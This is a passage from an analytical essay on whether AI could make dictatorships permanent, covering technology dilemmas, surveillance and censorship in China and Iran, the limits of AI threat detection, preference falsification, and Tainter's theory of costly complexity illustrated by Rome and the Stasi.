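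A government of copies would therefore be most stable if the original cared little which copy held power or whether any particular copy survived. Such a person is unlikely to have fought his way to the top of a dictatorship. The kind of narcissist or psychopath MacAskill expects to find there might be safer with AI enforcers that had no ambitions of their own than with copies of himself.

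## The choice between technological progress and political control

Even a ruler with no factions to fear has to decide how much new technology to allow. New technology makes a country richer and its army stronger, but it also gives people new skills and ways to communicate, and it can enrich groups that might one day replace the ruler. This is the technology version of the dictator's dilemma. *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?* (Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues, 2024) studies the information version, in which repression leaves a ruler less secure by hiding how discontented people are.

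A skeptic can use the technology version to argue that no regime will last:

1. A regime that allows new technology will eventually allow something that helps to bring it down.
2. A regime that blocks new technology will fall behind, and outsiders will then overpower it.
3. Every regime must either allow new technology or block it, so every regime will eventually fall.

### Email and democracy

The technology version draws heavily on the work of Christopher Kedzie, who worked at the American research organisation RAND in the 1990s. In *Democracy and Network Interconnectivity*, Kedzie (1995) compared countries' scores for political freedom in 1993–94 with their access to the four main email networks. Each country could score up to four points per network, based on its number of connected computers per person. Among countries with more than a million people, email access predicted democracy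 better than income, schooling or life expectancy. Each extra point was associated with a democracy score about 5 percent higher.

Email access and democracy might be linked because democracies adopted email sooner. To test this, Kedzie used only the part of email access that literacy and telephone lines could predict. That part was still linked to democracy, and he found no sign that democracy led to more email. But this method is valid only if literacy and telephones affect democracy solely through email, which is hard to believe. Email access was also so closely correlated with income (0.84) that their effects were difficult to separate.

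Kedzie thought networks let people learn how others lived abroad and tell the world about abuses at home. He inferred that governments that suppressed the new technology to protect their power would do so "essentially at the peril of economic growth".

Better communication doesn't always endanger a dictator, however. In *When Can Citizen Communication Hinder Successful Revolution?*, Shadmehr and Bernhardt (2017) point out that it helps people coordinate a revolt but also spreads bad news about what might replace the regime. In their model, the bad news outweighs the help with coordination when life under the regime is bad enough, because people who would otherwise have revolted learn reasons not to.

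### Why a ruler might prefer a poorer country

*Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2006) explains why some rulers have kept their countries poor, even though a ruler who collects taxes should want a rich country. In the model, a ruler decides whether to adopt a new technology, and citizens then decide whether to replace the ruler. A newcomer would always adopt the technology, so citizens have some reason to remove a ruler who refuses it. But adopting it also disrupts the arrangements that keep the ruler in power. It might, for example, enrich a rival group or cause unrest where the ruler has few troops.

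The model uses three quantities. The technology multiplies output by α, which is more than 1. The ruler's advantage over challengers is μ if he adopts the technology. If he blocks it, the advantage is γμ, where γ is at least 1. His chance of staying in power is then

- ½ + μ if he adopts the technology
- ½ + γμ − (α − 1) if he blocks it

where a result below 0 counts as 0 and a result above 1 counts as 1. The term α − 1 appears because citizens lose that much extra output by keeping a ruler who blocks. The ruler takes a fixed share of output, so he adopts the technology if α times his chance of surviving adoption is at least as high as his chance of surviving if he blocks it.

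Suppose the technology would raise output by 10 percent, so α is 1.1, and γ is 3:

| Ruler's advantage (μ) | Chance of staying if he adopts | Chance of staying if he blocks | Payoff from adopting | Payoff from blocking | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 40% | 0.55 | 0.40 | Adopts |
| 0.1 | 60% | 70% | 0.66 | 0.70 | Blocks |
| 0.3 | 80% | 100% | 0.88 | 1.00 | Blocks |
| 0.5 | 100% | 100% | 1.10 | 1.00 | Adopts |

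A ruler with no advantage adopts the technology because citizens will probably throw him out if he doesn't, while a completely secure ruler adopts it because he has nothing to fear. With these numbers, rulers block the technology when μ is between about 0.08 and 0.41, because they face too little competition to be forced to adopt it but too much to feel safe if they do.

Rulers are also more likely to block a technology if they have a large income that doesn't grow with it, such as rents from feudal estates, and less likely to block it if a foreign power might invade. The ruler with an advantage of 0.1 narrowly prefers to block without such a threat. But if he has an 80 percent chance of avoiding conquest without the technology and an 88 percent chance with it, his payoffs become 0.56 from blocking and 0.58 from adopting, so he adopts it.

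The model is a problem for the skeptic because, if AI enforcers could make a ruler completely secure, he could accept new technology without fear and the dilemma would disappear. But this depends on the model's assumption that such a ruler faces no risk at all from adopting new technology. Over a million years, even a very small risk from each invention would add up.

### Railways and guns

Acemoglu and Robinson use their model to interpret nineteenth-century Europe. Emperor Francis I of Austria refused a steam railway "lest revolution might come into the country", and Tsar Nicholas I of Russia also held back industry. After Russia lost the Crimean War in 1856, Nicholas's successor freed the serfs and began building railways on a large scale. Industry brought the unrest that earlier rulers had feared, and a revolution followed in 1905. The landowning elites of Britain and later Germany were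 more secure and did less to obstruct industry. With Britain in 1900 set at 100, industrial output per head in 1913 was 85 in Germany, 32 in Austria-Hungary and 20 in Russia.

The two economists acknowledge that these interpretations are speculative. They had no separate measure of how secure each elite was, so they may have judged some elites secure partly because those elites allowed industry.

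Japan seems at first to be a much clearer example of a regime giving up a dangerous technology. Portuguese traders brought muskets to Japan in 1543, and guns played a large part in the civil wars that ended with the Tokugawa family ruling as shoguns from 1603. Noel Perrin argued in *Giving Up the Gun* that the Japanese abandoned guns from 1637 until an American fleet arrived in 1853. Kirkus Reviews called this history's one successful case of turning back the clock.

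The Japanese never gave up guns altogether. According to MLIT's *Guns in Early Modern Japan*, a Japanese government text, the shoguns tightly restricted who could make and own weapons, but gunsmiths kept supplying the shoguns. Howell (2009), in *The Social Life of Firearms in Tokugawa Japan*, argues that people mostly thought of guns as farm tools for scaring off or killing animals that damaged crops. Guns clearly became weapons again only from the 1840s, when rural people grew worried about masterless samurai and other disorderly groups.

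Gun design did stagnate, but scholars disagree about why. One explanation is that peace left little reason to improve weapons. The blog post *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 4)* (lupusyonderboy, 2021) quotes Alexander Astroth, who argues instead that the shoguns deliberately ended innovation. If peace is enough to stop an arms race, a future world government without rivals might need little effort to prevent new weapons, but if the shoguns had to suppress innovation, it might have to do the same.

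Foreign pressure ended this arrangement. Britain's defeat of China in 1842 alarmed Japan's rulers, and the American fleet showed that they were vulnerable too. The Tokugawa regime fell in 1868, partly because it had blocked technology. The oligarchy that replaced it combined technological progress with political control. It industrialised quickly, but it also strengthened central government, broke the power of the great lords and entrusted much of industry to a few wealthy families with close ties to the state.

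### Choosing which technologies to allow

The Soviet Union restricted some technologies while investing heavily in others. Offices kept photocopiers, which gave ordinary citizens a new way to criticise the Party, under lock and key, and dissidents copied banned writing on typewriters with carbon paper. The same government developed rockets, which gave citizens no such means of criticism, and put the first satellite into orbit in 1957 and the first person in 1961.

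Computing is a less clear example of political fear holding back technology. In 1970 the Soviet leadership declined to fund Viktor Glushkov's full plan for a national computer network, but the historian Benjamin Peters puts much of the blame on rivalry between ministries. In 1985 the government made computing a school subject, even though many schools had no computers. The Soviet Union therefore fell behind partly because it couldn't build and distribute the technology it wanted.

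China has been much more successful at combining growth with censorship. Since Kedzie wrote his paper, more than a billion people in China have gone online and the economy has grown several times larger, while the government has blocked many foreign websites and censored domestic ones. The economy might have grown faster with a free internet, but censorship has not left China poor or forced the Communist Party from power.

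### Facial recognition in China

New technology can also make an autocracy more secure. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) tested this in *AI-tocracy* with data from China. They collected 9,267 cases of political unrest between 2014 and 2020 from news reports, including protests, demands and threats. They identified 28,023 contracts that security agencies had signed with facial-recognition companies, out of nearly three million government contracts between 2013 and 2019. They also examined software registrations for 7,837 such companies.

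Security agencies bought more facial-recognition AI in the three months after local unrest. When unrest in a prefecture, an administrative area below a province, rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how widely figures vary), purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations. The agencies also bought more surveillance cameras. After buying AI, they hired fewer police, and a larger share of new recruits had desk jobs.

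A local economic boom, for example, might have increased both unrest and purchases. To address this, Beraja and colleagues used the weather. When unrest was breaking out elsewhere in China, conditions such as thunder and rain affected whether it also occurred in a particular prefecture. An algorithm selected the combinations of weather conditions that best predicted unrest, and the researchers then measured how agencies responded to the predicted unrest. The estimated effect on purchases rose to between 0.35 and 0.38 standard deviations.

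They used the weather again to test whether the purchases worked. Weather that usually led to unrest had a weaker effect in places where security agencies had already bought a lot of AI. One standard deviation more AI reduced the effect by about a quarter, though the margin of error runs from almost no reduction to about half. A similar increase in AI and cameras together reduced the effect by at least half. AI bought by hospitals, schools and other public bodies made no clear difference, which makes it less likely that generally better local government explains the result.

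The companies benefited too. After a company won its first security contract in an area with recent unrest, it produced about ten more software products over the next two years, an increase of nearly 49 percent, and about five of them were for commercial customers. Winning such a contract also made a company 3 to 4 percentage points more likely to start exporting, in an industry where very few companies exported. Beraja and colleagues found no sign that companies without contracts suffered.

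"AI-tocracy", a study of facial recognition in China, concludes that autocracy and innovation can strengthen each other: unrest leads the government to buy AI, the purchases help companies develop better AI, and that AI helps prevent further unrest. The paper suggests that Soviet aerospace may have followed a similar pattern. But it doesn't claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability, and it does not establish whether facial recognition drew resources away from other fields.

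A regime with fewer protests also won't necessarily last longer. In November 2022, after the study's data end, people in many Chinese cities protested against Covid restrictions despite the cameras, and the government dropped most of the restrictions within weeks. Facial recognition is also unusually convenient for a dictator, because it uses data the police already collect and gives citizens no new way to talk to each other. The study shows that innovation doesn't always weaken an autocracy, but the skeptic's first premise holds if even one invention eventually does.

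### Chatbots and downloadable models

Chatbots pose a harder problem for censors, because people can ask them about anything. China's rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require public services to uphold "core socialist values". The rules exempt companies and research institutes that develop AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. This lets the government censor what most citizens see without imposing the same limits on research. Changes to China's Cybersecurity Law that took effect in January 2026 similarly combine support for AI research with closer oversight of its risks.

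In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to the best American systems of the time in mathematics and programming. DeepSeek's chatbot refused to discuss the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square. Political censorship evidently did not stop the company from building a very capable model. The full damage from censorship is hard to measure, partly because American restrictions on chip exports were also holding back Chinese developers.

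DeepSeek also published R1's weights, the numbers that determine how the model responds, so anyone with suitable hardware could run and change it. A month later, the American company Perplexity released a version it had retrained to answer politically sensitive questions. A government can order a company to alter its chatbot, but it can't recall every copy people have downloaded. Publishing weights may help Chinese companies win users abroad, but it makes their models harder for the Chinese government to control. Kedzie's dilemma may therefore be a bigger problem with these models than with facial recognition.

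*Algorithmic A-Legality* describes AI agents that run on decentralised networks and manage their own money and computing resources. It argues that authoritarian governments are just as vulnerable as democracies, because they too want growth from AI and will build the technology into their own institutions. But even decentralised software needs chips and electricity. A government that controlled the supply of both could make powerful models very difficult to run in secret, particularly if it ruled the whole world.

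### Stopping technological progress

The skeptic's second premise fails if a regime has no outside rivals. War pushed Russia to industrialise, and the arrival of a foreign fleet pushed Japan to do the same, but a world government could block new technology without falling behind anyone. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* treats such stagnation as an extreme way to protect an institution's values. A less drastic option would be to stop only the philosophical reasoning that might change those values.

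Stopping technological progress could greatly improve a regime's chance of surviving. Suppose each major invention has a 1 in 1,000 chance of bringing the regime down. If the regime allowed one every decade, it would face 100,000 inventions in a million years and have practically no chance of surviving them all. If it stopped after the first 100, it would have about a 90 percent chance of surviving those and would face no more.

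Everyone would have to obey the ban. Finnveden and colleagues think that a dominant institution might need only enough surveillance to stop other people from making weapons of mass destruction, building a rival institution or settling in space. Settlers would be especially dangerous to a regime that had stopped inventing things, because they could keep developing technology beyond its reach and return centuries later with a large advantage, like the one the American fleet had over Japan.

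The regime could not safely stop technological progress until it had the technology to enforce the ban. It would need loyal AI systems, effective surveillance and energy sources that did not depend on sunlight. Until then, it would face the ordinary dilemma of depending on inventions that might also help its enemies.

Stopping would also harm the people who lived under the regime. They would never get cures for diseases that doctors could not already treat, and the regime might become worse at dealing with surprises. Perrin thought Japan's experience with guns proved that a society without economic growth could still be prosperous and civilised. In *A Giant Step Back*, a review of Perrin's book, the historian Watt (1979) could not see how Japan's experience proved this. Japan had stopped improving one type of weapon, while its farming and trade continued to develop.

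Finnveden and colleagues also acknowledge that a civilisation that stopped technological progress too early might never be able to leave Earth, which the expansion of the Sun will make uninhabitable in a few billion years. A regime that hoped to last longer could develop space travel before it stopped, or stop for a very long time and then resume research. It would have billions of years to work slowly and test each step, but resuming research would bring back some of the dangers it had stopped to avoid.

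It is also unclear why a ruler would want to stop technological progress. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, a ruler secure enough to ban new technology everywhere would choose to adopt it, because he would become richer without losing any security. To ban it anyway, he would have to care more about making the regime last than about anything new technology could give him. He would also have to keep choosing the ban, unless he had bound himself to it.

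## What rulers fail to learn about the people they watch

A ruler who has decided how much technology to allow still has to find out whether his subjects are about to rebel, and frightened people are poor informants. Ronald Wintrobe (1998), in *The Dictator's Dilemma*, observed that a dictator can make people cheer but can't tell whether they mean it. One of his examples is the Roman emperor Nero, who was proud of his lyre playing. Greek cities sent Nero every prize they had for it, and some of their delegates begged him to sing after dinner, so he concluded that only the Greeks really listened to music.

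In the information version of the dictator's dilemma, the more people fear a ruler, the less they tell him about what they think, so a more powerful ruler has more reason to feel insecure. Wintrobe (2001) concludes that repression alone is not enough to keep a dictator in power.

A skeptic can build on this:

1. People who fear a regime hide what they think of it.
2. A regime that doesn't know what people think will eventually notice a revolt too late to stop it.
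3. A regime that rules by fear will therefore fall in the end.

A defender of the permanence thesis can reply that a future regime would not have to ask people what they think, because AI systems could read their messages, follow their movements and work out who was dangerous.

### Why revolts surprise everyone

In *Sparks and prairie fires*, the economist Timur Kuran (1989) uses the term "preference falsification" for publicly expressing a political preference that differs from one's private preference. In his model, people weigh the rewards and punishments for taking a side against the discomfort of lying about their views. Joining the opposition becomes more rewarding as more people join it, so each person has a point at which they will switch sides.

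Suppose a hundred people all privately want their government gone. One will protest alone. Two others will each join once they see two people protesting, the next person will join after seeing three, the next after seeing four, and so on. The first person protests and nobody follows. But if one of the two who were waiting for two protesters becomes slightly braver and needs to see only one, two people are now protesting. That brings out a third, who brings out a fourth, until all hundred are protesting. A secret poll would have found unanimous opposition before and after the change.

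Kuran's historical cases are the French Revolution of 1789, the Russian Revolution of February 1917 and the Iranian Revolution of 1978–79. Louis XVI thought the middle class was his strongest base of support. Early in 1917, Lenin said in a speech in Switzerland that people his age would be dead before the revolution came to Russia. Three days before the tsar fell, the British ambassador reported "some disorders" but "nothing serious". In September 1977, sixteen months before the shah fled, the CIA judged his position very secure.

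Even Iran's revolutionaries did not expect the shah to fall when he did. In the spring of 1978, Ayatollah Khomeini told close associates that the shah would manage to suppress the unrest. That December, Khomeini's aides were still looking for a country that would take him when his French visa expired the following April. Perfect surveillance of private conversations would have shown the shah how many people hated him, but not when he would fall, because nobody knew.

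Kuran chose these revolutions because they were surprising, so they can't show how often surprise brings down a government. Popular uprisings removed only about one in nine of the dictators in Svolik's count. And a government that fails to foresee a revolt may still crush it.

### Rulers who can act without knowing

In December 1989, Nicolae Ceaușescu addressed a crowd that his officials had assembled in Bucharest. Film of the speech shows his shock when people began to jeer. Gehlbach and colleagues use this case to introduce a model of Wintrobe's dilemma, in which a ruler who sees signs of public support must decide whether to call out the security forces anyway. Calling them out is expensive and may be unnecessary, but without them an unpopular ruler will fall to any challenge.

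In the model, repression has two effects. It makes apparent support less informative, because people who dislike the ruler are more likely to cheer. It also makes the security forces cheaper to use, because they are already in place. Suppose the ruler starts with a 40 percent chance of being popular, and the opposition will challenge him only if it thinks there is more than a 30 percent chance that he is unpopular. The table uses invented figures for three levels of repression:

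| Repression | Chance that an unpopular ruler sees apparent support | Chance that he is popular, if he sees it | Cost of calling out the forces, as a share of the value of power | What happens when he sees it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 20% | 77% | 80% | The opposition believes the support is real and stays quiet |
| Moderate | 50% | 57% | 50% | He saves the money, the opposition challenges him, and he falls 43% of the time |
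| Severe | 90% | 43% | 10% | He calls out the forces every time and survives |

The third column comes from Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability based on new evidence. In the moderate case it gives 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5), or about 0.57.

In the model, a severely repressive ruler knows the least about his subjects but keeps power because he can use force so easily that he doesn't need to know more. AI enforcers could put a regime in this position. But the model assumes that the security forces always succeed when the ruler calls them out, and for a regime to last a million years, they would have to almost never fail.

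Gehlbach and colleagues also find that a ruler can ease the dilemma by holding elections he partly controls. The elections have to be honest enough for a victory to persuade the opposition. In the moderate case above, the best design raises his chance of survival from 57 to 82 percent. He wins whenever he is popular and rigs a little over half of the elections he would otherwise lose. He has to accept losing the rest, and rulers in Poland and Chile had to step down after losing votes they had allowed.

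### False alarms and missed threats

A ruler might want to arrest the few people who are dangerous instead of sending troops against everyone. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, argue that AI can't pick these people out reliably from a whole population. Any system that estimates how risky people are needs a threshold above which the police act. Lowering the threshold catches more real opponents but also more innocent people, who may turn against the regime as a result, while raising it misses more opponents. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this the autocrat's calibration dilemma, and they think no amount of data or engineering will remove it.

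The problem is worse when real threats are rare. In their example, a system that is 99 percent accurate scans a million people, of whom ten are real threats. It will probably catch nine or all ten of them. But it will also wrongly flag 1 percent of the other 999,990, or about 10,000 people, so only about one in a thousand of the people it flags is a threat.

That is still a hundred times better than picking people at random, and whether it is good enough depends on what the regime does to the people it picks. Questioning 10,000 people politely wastes some time, but imprisoning them gives their families and friends a reason to hate the regime.

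Anastasopoulos and Lian's main evidence is China's health-code system, which labelled people green, yellow or red during the Covid pandemic and stopped those with the wrong colour from travelling or entering public places. The system sent some healthy people into quarantine with no explanation or workable appeal. In 2022, officials in Henan province reportedly turned people's codes red to stop them from travelling to protest about their frozen bank deposits. Nationwide protests that November led the government to drop most Covid restrictions. Anastasopoulos and Lian see this as an example of "threshold whiplash", their term for cycles of tightening and sudden loosening.

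The codes are an imperfect test of their theory. They tracked the risk of infection rather than disloyalty, and the officials in Henan abused the system deliberately, so a more accurate system would not have stopped them. People also protested against the lockdowns themselves, which would have been unpopular however well the codes worked. The Communist Party remained in power and detained some of the protesters afterwards.

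After the protests that began in 2022, Iran's government installed AI cameras to identify women who broke the rules on covering their hair, but many women kept breaking them. The cameras also did not prevent the protests of January 2026, the largest since the revolution of 1979, in which millions of people took part across all 31 provinces. Anastasopoulos and Lian write that the regime survived through extreme violence, using live ammunition and foreign militias, and that the death toll may have exceeded 30,000.

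This supports their view that surveillance fails to prevent revolts, but it counts against the further claim that such failures bring regimes down. The Iranian government matched the severely repressive ruler in the table. It still needed people willing to shoot protesters, and AI enforcers might remove that need.

A regime may also not care about false alarms. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) describes the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, a police system that uses advanced computer vision to gather data on the Uyghur minority in Xinjiang, China. Investigations found that the system used simple rules to decide whom to detain, and that some of its warning signs were as arbitrary as a change of facial expression. These methods made mass detention possible. A government that wants to terrorise a whole group has little reason to make its system more accurate.

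Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI works much better when the police already know whom they are looking for. Moscow's metro has a face-recognition payment system, and Sania and colleagues report that by 2022 the authorities had used it to detain 141 people for taking part in protests. Many previous protesters said the police arrested them ahead of major holidays, before any protest had taken place.

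### Whether better AI would help

Anastasopoulos and Lian write that no amount of processing power can change the arithmetic of rare events, but better AI could reduce false alarms by lowering the error rate. In their example, which has ten real threats, a system that wrongly flagged only one in 100,000 innocent people would produce about ten false alarms.

A regime could also get there by repeating the check. Suppose it runs a second test, also 99 percent accurate, on everyone the first one flagged, and the two tests make their mistakes independently:

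| Tests passed | Innocent people still under suspicion | Real threats still under suspicion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 10,000 | 9.9 |
| 2 | About 100 | 9.8 |
| 3 | About 1 | 9.7 |

Anastasopoulos and Lian object that alerts pile up faster than human analysts can review them. That is a serious problem for today's governments. But a regime with plenty of capable AI systems could assign one to investigate each of the 10,000 suspects, if it could afford to.

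The calculation depends heavily on the two tests making independent mistakes. If both tests read the same messages, a novelist writing about a revolution might fail both. If the second test repeats the first one's mistake for half of the 10,000 innocent people and clears nearly all of the other half, about 5,050 people remain under suspicion instead of 100.

Using AI systems from different companies would not guarantee independent tests. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that ChatGPT and Claude both gave more favourable answers about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English, and attributes this to state media in the training data. The study wasn't about surveillance, but it shows how separately built systems can acquire the same bias from similar data. Tests would be more independent if they drew on different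 kinds of evidence, such as messages, payments and a long interview.

People also change their behaviour once they know what the system looks for. Anastasopoulos and Lian connect this to Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Dissidents can use coded language, leave their phones at home or hold up blank sheets of paper. Such evasion mostly affects the last column of the table. The 2 or 3 percent of threats that the system misses would be the most careful plotters rather than a random sample, and a third test might miss them for the same reason as the first.

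A conspirator who never writes anything down and trusts nobody is hard to find, but he will also struggle to recruit anyone. These precautions therefore protect small plots better than mass movements.

The example also assumes that ten people are threats and the rest are harmless, which isn't true of mass movements. In Kuran's account of revolution, almost anyone might become a rebel once enough others have. The regime could arrest all ten committed opponents and still face an uprising by people whom its system had correctly classified as harmless the week before. To prevent this, the regime would need to know how each person would respond to what others did, which is much harder to learn than who hates the government.

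### Learning from frightened people

AI censorship systems learn from examples of dissenting posts, but people living under repression censor themselves and write few of them. The political scientist Eddie Yang calls this the authoritarian data problem in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*. Yang finds that AI censorship in China becomes less accurate as repression increases, especially during political crises, when people write things they had previously avoided.

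Farrell (2023), in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be*, describes an experiment in which Yang scored 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese social media platform, using a model that a Chinese social media company used to detect politically sensitive content. Training a system on more Weibo posts barely improved it. Adding posts that Chinese speakers had written on Twitter, where Chinese censors could not delete them, made it significantly more accurate.

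Free countries therefore help censors by letting people speak openly. Law (2026), a Hong Kong democracy activist, argues in *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* that foreign data is less useful than this suggests, because people inside China use slang and coded phrases that rarely appear abroad. Law advises Chinese people on Western platforms to write plainly, so that they don't give the censors examples of coded speech.

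A world government would have no free countries whose speech it could study. It could keep old archives of free speech, but these would become less useful as language and grievances changed. This is awkward for the permanence thesis, since Finnveden and colleagues expect a regime to be safest once it has no outside rivals.

But the problem may shrink as AI improves. Yang argues that better algorithms and more computing power are not enough to solve it, but his experiment tested systems that learned from examples of sensitive posts. A more capable system might work out why people were holding up blank paper without having seen earlier examples. Censors can also react quickly once they notice a new subject. In September 2025, a live microphone picked up Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin talking about organ transplants and living to 150. Law reports that when a user of the messaging app WeChat sent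 a colleague a joke about Xi and immortality, the message never arrived.

Censorship can also make a government's own AI less useful. In Truex's interview *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?*, the political scientist Jennifer Pan describes asking DeepSeek's chatbot about visiting a section of the Great Wall. When Mao Zedong came up, the chatbot deleted the whole conversation, including the ticket information. Pan and her colleague Molly Roberts say that Chinese models still perform very well on most tasks, and a government could give its own analysts an uncensored version.

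Propaganda is harder to remove, because it is in the training data. According to *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, a summary by Waight and colleagues in Good Authority, Chinese state-produced news was 41 times more common than Chinese-language Wikipedia in a typical training set. When they trained a model on additional state-coordinated text, it stopped describing China as an autocracy and called it a democracy. A ruler who asked such a system how people felt about him might get his own propaganda back. His engineers could filter it out, but they would need another source for what people really thought.

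### Knowledge that depends on free choice

Some of the information a ruler needs may not exist anywhere for him to collect. *Liberalism Forever* (Goldstein and Salib 2026) makes this argument about economic planning, drawing on the economist Friedrich Hayek. He argued that much of the knowledge an economy needs is scattered among millions of people who could not put it into words. A commuter may not know how much a shorter journey is worth to her until she has to choose between two flats at different rents. Her choice then affects rents, from which builders can infer where people want to live.

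Goldstein and Salib distinguish between combining information and eliciting it, both of which markets do. Computers are getting better at combining information without markets. But markets elicit information by giving people real choices at real prices, and it is much less clear how a planner with advanced AI could replace that. On a stronger view, which they also take from Hayek, the choice creates the information, so an AI system could not find it in a commuter's head before she chooses.

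Even if this is right, a dictator could allow markets and still ban opposition parties, as China has done. He would have to let people make economic choices, such as which flat to live in, without letting them choose their government. A world government without rivals could also survive a badly run economy for a very long time. If machines did nearly all the work, planners would no longer need the unspoken knowledge of human workers, though they would still have to find out what consumers wanted.

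Goldstein and Salib also concede that better prediction would weaken the argument that democracy works because voters collectively know more than any ruler. If AI could predict what the commuter would choose, it might not matter that she had not chosen yet. But Goldstein and Salib think other arguments for democracy, such as its ability to correct mistakes, would become stronger.

The stronger version of Hayek's argument may apply better to revolts than to flats. Many people don't know whether they would join an uprising until a crowd is outside their window, and their decision depends on who else is in it. The regime can't safely find out by experiment, as a shop can by changing a price, because a large enough experiment would be a revolt, but it can run smaller experiments. Farrell notes that authoritarian governments conduct opinion polls that only officials may read and set up petition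 systems, so that they can learn about grievances without citizens finding out how many others share them.

### Subjects designed to be loyal

All of these difficulties arise because some people want to be rid of their ruler. MacAskill, in his essay for Forethought, suggests that a future ruler could remove that desire. He expects most future beings to be AI systems, whose makers will choose their preferences, and he thinks it will probably become possible to choose the preferences of human children too. A dictator could then create a population that sincerely approved of him. MacAskill points out that such a regime need not be totalitarian, because a ruler who is certain that people will never rebel has no reason to watch them.

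If this worked, it would defeat the skeptic's argument at its first step, since people who love their ruler have no reason to hide their views from him. It would also prevent Kuran's cascades, because a hundred people who all want the government to stay will not overthrow it, whatever order they come in.

But the ruler would first have to govern the people who were already alive, and they might object to his plans for their children. He would also need to know that the design had worked. A person who only pretended to be loyal would give the same answers as one who really was, so the ruler would have to inspect people's minds himself or trust someone else to do it. In a population of ten billion, a design that failed once in a million would leave 10,000 people who might oppose him. They would be less dangerous than 10,000 dissidents are today, because hardly anyone would want to join them,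 but he would still have to watch the population.

A ruler who designed his subjects to approve of him also could not learn from their approval how well he was governing. If Nero had designed an audience to truly love his lyre playing, he still would not have known whether he played well. To find out, a ruler would have to design subjects loyal enough never to overthrow him but honest enough to tell him when he was wrong.

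## The rising cost of complex systems of control

Watching a population costs money, and so does acting on what the watchers find. In *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988), the archaeologist Joseph Tainter set out a general theory of how such costs can ruin a society. Skeptics can apply it to a regime that tries to remove every threat to its rule.

In Tainter's theory, societies solve problems by becoming more complex. They add offices, rules and specialists, which take resources to maintain and which people rarely abolish. Since people first try general solutions that need few resources, later solutions tend to need more and achieve less. At some point each extra unit of resources brings a smaller benefit than the one before, which economists call diminishing marginal returns.

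Much of the later spending only keeps things as they are. If a ruler gives a city free bread to keep it quiet, people come to expect the bread, and he must offer something else to win more loyalty. Running costs gradually use up the society's reserves. A plague or an invasion that it could once have survived may then bring it down, and some of its people may decide they would be better off without it.

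### The later Roman Empire

Rome's early conquests brought in more than they cost. In 167 BC the Romans seized the treasury of Macedonia and stopped taxing themselves, and the annexation of Pergamon in 130 BC doubled the state's budget. By the end of Augustus's reign in AD 14, Rome had taken most of the rich lands within reach. It then had to pay for governing and defending them out of each year's harvest.

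The strain showed in Rome's coinage. In AD 64 the emperor Nero began adding more base metal to the denarius, the main silver coin, which had been about 98 percent silver. It was less than 60 percent silver under Septimius Severus (193–211), and by the 260s the coin that had largely replaced it was less than 5 percent silver. A measure of wheat that cost half a denarius in the second century had an official price of 100 denarii in 301.

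Much of Rome's spending went to the army. A legionary's yearly pay rose from 225 denarii under Augustus to 750 by 235, partly because emperors with a weak hold on the throne needed the soldiers' support. The army grew from just over 300,000 men before 235 to about 650,000 by the end of the fourth century, and the emperor Diocletian may have doubled the bureaucracy as well. The extra spending brought in no new wealth and at best preserved what the empire already had.

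Farmers paid most of the cost of the late Roman state. Small landowners owed about a third of their crops in tax, and one writer complained that taxes had doubled between 324 and 364. In some provinces farmers abandoned between a third and a half of the arable land. Tainter considers soil exhaustion, labour shortages and raids as explanations, but finds overtaxation more convincing. Some Romans welcomed the invaders.

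Tainter also points out that Rome recovered from huge losses to Hannibal in the third century BC, but was badly weakened in AD 378 by losses at Hadrianople that were smaller relative to the empire's size. The last western emperor fell in 476.

This evidence has other possible explanations. *Toward a General Theory of Societal Collapse* (2018) points out that Tainter's book never mentions the exhaustion of Rome's silver and gold mines in Spain. If the mines were running out, the coins might have lost silver even without a larger army or bureaucracy. Tainter's argument also doesn't easily explain why the eastern half of the empire, which inherited a similar army and administration, lasted nearly a thousand years longer.

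Tainter's *Social complexity and sustainability* (2006) explains how the Eastern Roman Empire recovered after losing its richest provinces in the seventh century. The government halved soldiers' pay twice and gave them land to support themselves. It also merged the civil administration of the provinces into the army. After 840 the empire nearly doubled in size. Rising costs therefore don't have to end in collapse if rulers are willing to simplify. But a regime that relied on total control could simplify only by accepting risks it had built its controls to remove.

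The theory is also hard to test. Tainter acknowledges that no ancient society that collapsed kept the records needed to measure its complexity and the benefits of that complexity. *A dynamic network model of societal complexity and resilience* (2021) finds that evidence on how complexity changes over time is still scarce. Without such measurements, it is easy to infer from a society's collapse that its returns must have been falling. Roman and Palmer (2019), in *Growth and Decline*, modelled the Roman Empire using the size of its army and the debasement of its coins, and concluded that preventing decline required a high degree of central control. If so, some of the spending that Tainter counts as a burden may have kept the empire going.

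### The Stasi and China

East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had 91,015 full-time staff at the end of October 1989, according to the historian Jens Gieseke in *Anatomie der Staatssicherheit*, a handbook from the Stasi archive. That was about one for every 180 people in the country. The Stasi also had around 189,000 informers, by the usual estimate.

The Stasi's staff more than doubled between 1968 and 1982. Gieseke finds that this growth had little to do with immediate threats to the regime. It was fastest when relations with the West were improving, and it had not slowed after the Berlin Wall closed the main escape route in 1961. Some of the new staff did have new people to watch, such as the Western diplomats and journalists who arrived in the 1970s.

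Much of the Stasi's growth was in administration and support. Between 1968 and 1982 the head-office department that dealt with churches and dissidents grew by 78 percent, while the personnel department grew by 406 percent. In the 1980s only about half of the Stasi's staff did intelligence or secret-police work, even broadly defined.

The Stasi also had to watch the regime's other enforcers. According to the Stasi-Mediathek, an online collection of Stasi documents, the head-office department responsible for the police grew from 38 staff in 1958 to 319 in 1989. By its figures, the department responsible for the army and border troops had 22,585 informers in 1987 and was watching nearly 300,000 soldiers and civilian employees. That is about one informer for every 13 people watched, although some informers came from outside the armed forces.

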